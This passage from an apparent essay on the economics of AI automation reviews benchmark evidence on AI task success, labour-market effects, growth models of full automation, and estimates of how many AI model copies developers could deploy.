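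Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could advance. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on nearly everything. The researchers found a rising tide. When a task takes a person ten times as long, AI's chance of producing acceptable work falls by only about 6.6 percentage points from the 60 percent average. On METR's software tasks, success falls about four times as steeply with task length, measured on the statistical model's scale. Newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60 percent to more than 70 percent.

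Mertens and colleagues infer that AI is unlikely to overtake workers suddenly across large groups of tasks, but their results leave more room for this than they suggest. In their model, success ranges from 67 percent on tasks of about six minutes to 44 percent on tasks of about five days, a narrow range for such different work. At the pace of improvement they found, the five-day tasks would reach any given success rate only about two and a half years after the six-minute ones. If firms in many industries need similar reliability before they switch, AI could overtake workers on many tasks within that time. This calculation understates the true spread, because tasks of the same length also differ, and some cost much more to check.

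If employers required AI to succeed 80 percent of the time, it would have qualified only for tasks of about five minutes or less throughout the study period. If the same trend continued to 2030, success rates would reach 88 to 97 percent. Mertens and colleagues consider that a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The study also covers only tasks on which an earlier model had predicted AI would save time. Every prompt contained all the information the AI needed, which a real employer would have to gather and pay for.

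Freelance projects are a harder test, and they have known prices. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects paid jobs such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields and represents over 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its finished work with the professional's. In October 2025, the best AI did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in Anthropic's November comparison, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

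These figures allow a rough test of the cost rule. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In July the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project. A client who tried it first would have avoided the professional's fee 15.8 percent of the time, saving about $95 per project on average. That is less than the $150 budget, so trying AI first wouldn't have paid even if checking were free. At a rate of 41.3 percent, the average saving is about $248. Subtracting the same budget leaves $98 for checking, enough for about four hours at the projects' average pay of about $24 an hour.

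By this calculation, the average project went from clearly not worth trying with AI to plausibly worth it in about four months. The calculation is crude because the budget is a ceiling rather than the actual spending, Fable 5.2 may have had a different budget, and the AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects. But it shows how quickly a steep rise in the success rate can change an employer's best choice.

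The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on freelance projects was flat or slightly higher on projects that take people longer. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The center's automated judge also badly overrated the newest models, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges accepted 6.3 percent. A client who used it to save money on human review would have accepted a lot of bad work.

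All such tests give the AI unusually tidy tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness. But they warn that a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained.

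Epoch AI's test of models on its own work came closer to covering a whole job, and no model met the standard for an employee. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model with that score saves less than 65 percent of the work, because someone still has to find and fix its errors, which can take longer than starting again.

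### What has happened to workers

AI often makes people more productive at a task before it replaces them. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage, and human wages rise as computers improve. Eventually computers do most jobs, and further improvement can push wages down.

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) looked for this turning point on a large online freelance platform. They compared freelancers before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do, as a control group. Relative to similar construction designers, translators took on 9.0 percent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 percent less, while web developers took on 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more. Most freelancers had no jobs in a typical month,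 which makes percentage changes hard to estimate, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes.

In their explanation, AI lowers a freelancer's costs but also shrinks the market for human work. Freelancers benefit overall until AI reaches what they call an inflection point, after which every further improvement hurts them. Translation had passed this point, but web development had not. Qiao and colleagues then extended the analysis to 11 more kinds of work and to the release of GPT-4. Some kinds of work went from benefit to harm and none went the other way, as the explanation predicts. The data end in October 2023, so they can't show whether web development has since passed the point.

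The effects of automation are harder to interpret in whole occupations than in freelance markets, because a job is a bundle of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Forty years ago both spent much of their time on routine records and calculations, and computers seemed likely to eliminate both jobs. Both occupations survived when computers became cheaper at some of their tasks. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks and left the ones that require expertise, so their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, so their pay fell and their numbers grew, because more people could now do the job.

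So far AI's effect on employment seems to be concentrated among beginners. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. We would expect this gap if AI first became good enough at the simple, well-specified tasks that firms give new hires, but also if firms in those industries had cut back on new hires for other reasons, so the gap alone can't establish the cause.

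Call centres should be among the first places where AI abruptly becomes cheaper than human workers, since much of the work consists of conversations on a narrow set of topics. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline followed more than ten years of growth, but it amounts to only about 2 percent a year. It began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's own association, cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still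 growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

None of this looks like the steep column in the table. Employment lags, though, because firms take time to adopt new tools and often shrink by not replacing people who leave. The employment figures therefore mostly reflect employers' decisions about earlier models, whereas the freelance tests measure what an employer could do with the current one.

### The horse and the engine

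The replacement of draught horses is the clearest historical case of a machine overtaking a worker. Engines improved gradually for two centuries, and for much of that time they made horses more valuable. Railways carried goods between cities, but horses still had to cart them to and from the station. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark puts the peak of England's working horse population at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules on American farms around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

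Horses began to lose their remaining jobs, such as pulling cabs, carts and ploughs, around 1901 because engines had become cheap and small enough to do them. No breakthrough in engines at that time explains the change. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept working, but it no longer covered their feed. A horse costs money to keep even when idle, so its owner had little reason to keep it once an engine was cheaper.

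The American decline was still fairly slow, averaging about 5 percent a year over 45 years, because engines took over different jobs at different times. Trams stopped using horses well before most farms did. A small farm with rough ground and its own hay might sensibly keep a team for decades after a large one had bought a tractor. Horses therefore support the claim that gradual progress can turn a complement into a substitute, but they are a poor example of machines becoming cheaper for all tasks at once.

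People have so far fared much better than horses when machines replaced their labor. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers were in agriculture, and today less than 2 percent are, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Most of their descendants found other work. A tractor could replace a farmhand in the field but couldn't do factory or office work, whereas a horse could do little besides physical labor. A general AI system might be able to do many of the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Their prospects would then depend on which tasks AI still can't do, and on how much those tasks are worth when everything else is cheap.

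## What happens when the last human tasks are automated

A firm that has automated 90 percent of its work still needs people for the rest. If it can't sell anything until those people finish, their pace limits how much it produces, and faster machines don't help. If AI takes over the last 10 percent too, the firm can grow as fast as it can buy machines. Economic models therefore predict much more growth from full automation than from 90 percent automation.

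### A model in which every task is needed

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate. An economy has 100 workers, and each unit of output takes one worker's labour, spread evenly over many tasks. Every task is necessary, and doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another. The economy also has enough computing power to do the work of 1,000 more workers, but only on tasks that AI can do. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks, people need to do only the remaining 1 − *f*. As long as people are the limit,

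output = 100 / (1 − *f*)

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Computing power in use, in workers | Output added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 5 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |
| 91% | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100% | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1 |

Each halving of the share of tasks done by humans doubles output, so most of the gain comes late. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the tasks every year, annual output growth would rise ninefold, from 11 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the ninth.

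Once about 91 percent of tasks are automated, all the computing power is in use. The economy now has the equivalent of 1,100 workers, and each unit of output still takes one worker's labour, so output can't exceed 1,100. Automating more tasks doesn't raise output, because there are no spare computers to do them. The limiting input therefore changes from people to computers before AI takes over the last task.

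Automating the last tasks matters again once computing power grows. If computing power doubles to the equivalent of 2,000 workers and AI can do 91 percent of the tasks, output rises only to 1,111 because human labor becomes the limit again. Output would rise to 2,100 if AI could do every task, and it would keep growing with each new computer.

The gain depends on how much computing power is available. If the computers could do the work of only 100 people, the switch would come at 50 percent and output would never pass 200. If they could do the work of 100,000, output would be 10,000 at 99 percent automation and 100,100 at full automation, a tenfold gain from the last 1 percent of tasks.

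*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers. That is about as many researchers as the world has, but a tiny addition to a global workforce of more than three billion. The estimate assumes that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites figures ten to a thousand times higher, which would cut the number of artificial researchers to between 10,000 and 1 million. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, so even from 10 million it would take nearly seven years to match the human workforce. AI that could do every job might therefore transform research well before it transformed everything else.

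Real economies also allow some substitution between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, gives a more general limit. With unlimited computing power, *L* workers can produce at most *L*(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)), where *f* is the share of tasks automated and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 90 percent automation, 100 workers could produce at most as much as 1,000 workers without automation if *σ* is 0, about 2,700 if it is 0.3, and 10,000 if it is 0.5. As *σ* approaches 1, the limit grows without bound.

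### Why full automation changes growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) study how AI would affect growth, using a model in which tasks can only partly substitute for one another. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in one industry, its prices fall and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Work whose productivity rises slowly, such as nursing, then takes up more of the economy and holds back overall growth.

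In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are necessary and expensive. So a lot of automation can happen without growth speeding up.

Once machines can do every task, output is the number of machines multiplied by what each one produces. Part of that output can be invested in more machines, and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. If the machines also keep getting better, the growth rate rises every year. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines do all the research as well, output can become infinite in a finite time, provided new ideas don't get too hard to find. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means only that growth would speed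 up until something outside the equations stopped it.

All this assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were exactly 1, growth could explode with only part of the work automated, and the last tasks would have no special importance.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still do all the research. Growth then depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year. Suppose a machine's yearly output is worth half a machine, owners reinvest 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year, without any new inventions. Today's economy can't grow that way because there soon aren't enough people to work with the extra machines.

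Automating research alone may not have the same effect, since the supply of human workers would still limit production. Trammell and Korinek think it would matter mainly by speeding the arrival of machines that can automate production. They also point out that full automation can eventually happen even if machines don't get cheaper. If someone could build a machine for each job at some fixed cost, rising wages would eventually make every one of them worth building. This is a reason to expect that AI will reach the economic threshold at some point, but it doesn't help predict when.

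Land and other natural resources could still hold growth back. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, the growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Labour is one such input and receives about two-thirds of income today, so technological progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of about 1.5 percent. If machines replaced labour and only natural resources remained scarce, receiving 5 percent of income, the same progress would produce growth of 20 percent. This assumes that machines can partly substitute for scarce resources. If they can't, resources eventually limit growth. Trammell and Korinek consider that limit distant, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

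### What happens to wages

In the illustration, an extra worker adds ten units of output at 90 percent automation, because idle computers can do nine-tenths of the work on each unit. Once computing power is the limit, an extra worker adds only one unit. If competition ties pay to what a worker adds, wages rise elevenfold as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes this transition as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can fall before full automation if AI learns tasks faster than the economy builds machines to do them. If there are always enough harder tasks that AI can't yet do, wages may rise forever.

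Restrepo finds that wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could replace a person. A worker is then worth hiring only for the computing power they save. But total wages don't fall below their level before AI arrived, because people could always set up an area without AI and produce what they used to. The illustration is consistent with both results, as the wage falls from 11 back to its starting level of 1.

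The guarantee covers total wages, so workers in particular occupations can still lose badly. It also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If people in the area without AI needed land, they would have to outbid the owners of data centres. Even if wages don't fall, workers' share of income keeps falling. In the illustration, they receive 100 of the 1,100 units at full automation, and less than 1 percent of output after computing power has grown a further tenfold.

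In Restrepo's basic model, output grows at the same rate as computing power, and somewhat faster if AI also does scientific research. Growth doesn't explode because he takes the growth of computing power as given. Aghion and colleagues get a growth explosion by letting the economy reinvest its output in more machines. The two results differ mainly over whether a richer, more automated economy can build computers faster.

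How abrupt the change is also depends on whether computing power or software limits automation. Restrepo finds that when computing power is scarce, the transition is gradual, and firms automate each task as they acquire enough computers. When computers are plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as AI learns it, and wages can suddenly rise or fall.

### Weak links in the past

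The most detailed case for slow change is *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by the Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They fit a weak-link model to US data and then use it to make projections. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. As with the market reports, most of the gain from automating a task comes after a machine takes it over, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have.

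They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, those businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would not have helped much, because the tasks still done by humans would have limited growth.

The weakest part of this history is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked an OpenAI research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. For private business as a whole, the tool estimated that 33 percent of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of what the tool reported, the estimated gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

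Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace labour find values below 1, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Data on computers also suggests a low value. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen.

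### Infinite software and a 2 percent gain

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP,

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2 percent, and with 0.3 by less than 1 percent. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work that a person could do remotely, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by a little under 20 percent.

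The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so these figures leave out anything that programmers replaced by the software would produce in other jobs. In the illustration with 100 workers, the entire gain came from people moving to tasks that AI couldn't do. If displaced workers and equipment moved and were just as productive in their new jobs, the exponent would become 1/(1 − *σ*). The gain from software would then be about 4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and the gain from cognitive work nearly 80 percent at 0.3. Many programmers would be less productive as electricians, so the actual gains probably lie between these figures and the earlier ones. Even a gain of 80 percent would happen only once, and it equals about 30 years of growth at 2 percent.

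### Growth that explodes slowly

In the full model, output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output again. Jones and Tonetti run two versions. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American business. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant.

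In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a later run of this version in which growth reaches 13 percent in 2040. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". The starting rate is about twice the actual long-run rate, so the dates are poor forecasts.

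Long-run growth depends on whether the last human tasks can be automated. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes in both versions. In the first version, though, these two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from decades of ordinary growth figures which path the economy was on.

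Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then explodes if the following number is above 1:

(human improvement + *x*/(1 − *σ*)) / growth of output

Here *x*, the model's main parameter, is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The first version has human improvement of 0.5 percent, *x* of 1.7 percent and output growth of 3 percent, which gives almost exactly 1. The second has *x* of 4 percent, which gives about 2. With the other numbers unchanged, the tipping point into explosive growth is an *x* of 1.75 percent, barely above the historical rate. Even just below that point, the model, which is known for predicting slow change, has growth eventually climbing to about 19 percent a year, though extremely slowly.

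### The argument over speed

Jones writes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Many people who expect rapid change could agree with that but expect machines to take over those links sooner. If machines have taken over 81 percent of tasks and take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, it will take about 145 years for people's share of all tasks to fall to 1 percent. At 20 percent a year, it would take about 13 years.

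A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor takes this position. It accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because general-purpose robots could match human workers around 2030. It also objects that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

Recent test results are evidence for faster automation, at least of digital work. In the 13 months to November 2026, the best AI's failure rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects fell by about 40 percent, roughly twenty times the historical pace of automation. But firms still have to adopt the system and check its work before these gains become automation, and the index doesn't cover physical work such as rewiring a house.

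Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's assumptions:

- New ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas companies would aim research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest.
- Ideas about AI are not separate from other ideas, so AI has no special ability to improve itself.
- The numbers that describe research come from past data, although AI may make researchers more productive.
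- There is no digital workforce that investment can expand separately from ordinary machines.
- Each task uses either people or machines, so better tools never make people faster at the bottleneck tasks.

Correcting any of these would probably make the model predict faster growth. The point about bottlenecks is weaker than it looks, because employers have had good reason to automate expensive human work for a century, and the historical rate already reflects their efforts. The digital workforce may also add little beyond faster automation, since machines in the model can already replace people. The objection to fixed numbers is harder to answer, because the past pace of automation is a poor guide if AI can learn a new job without engineers redesigning it. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

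Other economists have built models in which growth is faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by learning from data and take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the drag from slow-improving work, even though the tasks are complements.

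There are also reasons to expect weak links to last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify AI's work. If checking took 5 percent as much labour as doing the work, the 100 workers in the illustration could never produce more than 2,000 units, however capable the computers were. The paper also reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Acemoglu lowers the figure to less than 0.53 percent because some tasks are hard for AI to learn, as they depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success.

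New kinds of work could also add weak links, as web development did. Trammell and Korinek accept that this may make full automation further off than it looks from a list of today's tasks. But people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and a machine that had them all could also do the new tasks.

### When AI can do only cognitive work

AI that matched people at everything they do on a computer would still leave most physical work to people. If half the tasks in the illustration were physical, output could at most double. Planners, accountants and programmers would compete with cheap AI, while electricians and nurses became scarcer and better paid. This would greatly change who earns what, but growth would slow again once cognitive work was cheap.

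Estimates of the gain vary enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an attempt to estimate it from the shift to remote work during COVID. A thousandfold increase in remote labour would multiply output by 300 if the elasticity between remote and in-person work is 10, but only by 1.5 to 3 if it is 0.5. Its objection is that economists fit such formulas to small historical changes, so they can't rely on them for a change this large. The same problem affects calculations that assume infinite software.

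A single physical task could be enough to keep human labour as the limit on growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour persists, even with unlimited computing power, if machines can never do one essential physical task. With finite computing power, the task only has to be expensive enough to automate for this to hold. The human tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to last for decades include wiring renovated buildings, comforting patients with dementia and playing professional sport. Wiring is essential because an economy could not grow for long without it. Growth doesn't require robot athletes, so sport is closer to what Restrepo calls *supplementary* work, which people may keep doing without holding back the economy.

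Cognitive AI might remove the physical limit by inventing better robots. Aghion and colleagues model this possibility, and in their equations an explosion in machine intelligence then leads to an explosion in output. They also warn that some physical processes have little room to improve. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants became modestly more efficient and are approaching thermodynamic limits. Bayesian Investor thinks ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle to capable robots. If so, the gap between the cognitive and physical thresholds could be a few years, but it could be decades if dexterity needs its own breakthroughs.

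This limit affects AI research less than most industries because much of the research happens on computers, though it has its own bottlenecks (see "How fast the acceleration could be once it starts"). But people still build the chip factories, data centres and power lines that AI runs on. Until machines can do that work, the supply of computing power will depend on human labour.

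## Copying, deployment and the speed of adoption

An AI company can run a huge number of copies of a finished model without any further discoveries. Deployment could therefore cause an abrupt change even if AI never speeds up its own development. The size of the change depends on how many copies the available computers can run and how quickly firms find work for them.

### From one model to millions of copies

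A trained model is a large file of numbers. The developer pays once to find the right numbers, and any suitable computer with a copy of the file can then run the model. One copy can draft a contract while another debugs a program.

Training a model takes far more computation than running a single copy, so a company that can train one already has the hardware to run many copies. If training takes 10^26 operations over 100 days and the finished model uses 3 × 10^11 operations per token, the same computers running at the same rate could generate about 3 trillion tokens a day. Real output would be lower, because generating text usually uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

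Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out how many artificial researchers one developer could run:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day.
2. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day.
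3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers.
4. A day of research might take ten times more or fewer tokens, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

They conclude that one developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands.

The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert will cost about as much to run as today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI would run AI researchers on all the computing power that now serves its customers. If the company kept nine-tenths of that power for customers, it could run 2 million AI researchers. A model that works for eight hours may also achieve less than a good researcher would in the same time. "When AI research by AI becomes self-sustaining" discusses whether 20 million researchers would make progress much faster than a few thousand.

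If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the same computers could run a tenth as many. The last column uses Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens written and leaves out the tokens a model reads.

| Cost of running a copy, relative to today | Researchers, central estimate | Range | Price of one researcher-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million | $20 |
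| 10 times | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million | $200 |
| 100 times | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million | $2,000 |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 | $20,000 |

A tenfold increase in running costs would change little, because the company could still run about 200 times as many artificial researchers as the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading laboratories, and each would cost less than a human specialist. Epoch AI researchers David Roodman and Lynette Bye found that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, which could cancel the increase in about 11 months. A thousandfold increase would be an obstacle, since few researchers are worth $20,000 a day.

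Chan and colleagues follow a method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which gives a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting tokens into human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, and at that rate OpenAI could deploy 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million. A third method compares the processing power of OpenAI's computers with that of the human brain and gives about 100,000. Even that is ten times the staff of the leading laboratories, so the conclusion that digital workers would far outnumber those staff doesn't depend on the method.

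### Whether copying can create a jump

AI Impacts thinks the argument from copying is confused. Developers can copy any software cheaply, yet new software rarely causes a sudden change. A better audio player can spread to millions of machines, but those machines already have a slightly worse one. Similarly, copies of a new AI model would replace copies of a model that was nearly as good. AI Impacts accepts that copying could amplify a jump that had already happened for another reason, but doesn't see how it could create one.

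One reply is that the slightly worse model needed a human partner. Suppose a company has *P* people to supervise its AI, each copy needs a person's attention for a share *h* of its working time, and the computers can run *C* copies. Then

useful copies = *P*/*h* or *C*, whichever is smaller

With 1,000 people and enough computers for a million copies, the company can use 10,000 copies when *h* is 10 percent and 100,000 when it is 1 percent. If the next model needs no supervision, the company can use all million copies, even if that model is barely better at the work itself.

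The human partner also slows down each copy. If a copy does an hour's work in 3 minutes and then waits 30 minutes for someone to check it, removing the check makes the work 11 times as fast.

The reply shows that AI Impacts' audio player is a poor comparison, because nobody has to supervise an audio player. But the jump comes from removing the supervisor, and copying only determines how large it can be. The jump also happens only if the need for supervision disappears in one large step. If *h*, the supervision each copy needs, halves every six months, the number of useful copies doubles every six months until the computers are full, which is fast but smooth. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. That looks more like a rapid increase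 than a single step.

The jump also requires spare computers. A company that can supervise only 100,000 copies has little reason to buy hardware for a million. Once it no longer needed supervisors, a company without spare hardware could add copies only as fast as it added computing power. AI companies do have a reserve of sorts, because they could move chips from serving customers to other work.

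Even without a reserve, the number of AI agents could grow quickly by the standards of a human workforce. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Stewart (2026) reports in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief* that the upper bound is nearly 2 billion on cheap models. Slow construction of data centres could delay this growth.

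Automating physical work takes more than copying software. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that even if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work, factories would still have to build each one from physical components.

### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different reason to expect a jump. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that weak AI systems take a lot of tedious work to integrate, because firms have to change how their staff work and build software around the model. A "drop-in remote worker" would need much less integration work. It would join a company as a new employee does, read the documents, exchange messages with colleagues and work alone for weeks to finish a project.

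Aschenbrenner thought that integrating the weaker systems might take longer than inventing the drop-in worker. If so, much of their value would still be unused when the drop-in worker arrived, and the gain in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous", which he compared to a sonic boom.

Suppose a firm could spend $2 million reorganising its work around today's model and save $1 million a year. If its managers expect a much better model within a year, they should wait. The better model costs $100,000 to set up and saves $1.5 million a year, so it pays for itself in less than a month. The firm's yearly savings go from zero to $1.5 million, though the new model saves only 50% more than the old one would have.

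In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought models lacked three things that a drop-in worker would need: a new employee's knowledge of the company, the ability to work on a problem for a long time, and the ability to use a computer as people do. He expected models to have all three by the end of 2027. Models have since become much better at long tasks and computer use, but none of the six that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee.

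In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) doubts that drop-in workers will work out as planned and compares them to the first electric factories. Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came once they had redesigned the factory around small motors and the assembly line, which took 40 years.

This is good evidence that the largest gains from AI will come late, but weaker evidence against a sudden early gain, because labour makes up a much larger share of most firms' costs than power did of a factory's. A firm that replaced half its office staff without changing anything else would save a great deal of money, even if a redesigned firm could save more.

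Reliability is a more immediate problem. An AI that gets 70 percent of tasks right might succeed every time on the same 70 percent, in which case a firm can give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, someone has to check all its work, and it is not a drop-in replacement for a worker. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

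### What automating remote work could add

Epoch AI made the estimate that the Effective Altruism Forum critique disputes. It had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the tasks in a US government database and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. The five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13 percent of occupations.

Epoch then assumed that AI multiplies the supply of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and that about half the people it displaces move to in-person work. If the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is 0.5, US output roughly doubles. In that case, unlimited remote work alone raises output by a factor of 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The in-person workforce also grows from 66 to 83 percent of all workers, which raises output by another quarter, for a total factor of about 1.9. If the elasticity is 10, output grows more than tenfold.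 Spread over a decade, these gains would mean annual growth of more than 7 percent with the lower elasticity and more than 25 percent with the higher one.

Matthew Barnett, who made the estimate, considers the higher figure more likely, mainly because of what happened during the pandemic. About a third of American workers moved to remote work, but output fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett infers that remote work can easily replace in-person work. But most people who went home kept doing the same tasks. Their experience shows that jobs such as bookkeeping can be done from home, but it provides little evidence about whether more bookkeeping can make up for a shortage of plumbers.

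Barnett acknowledges that the pandemic may instead show that more work is remote than it seemed, but argues that the gain would be very large either way. It would be large in that case, but much smaller than tenfold. If half of all tasks were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, the same calculation would give at most a threefold gain.

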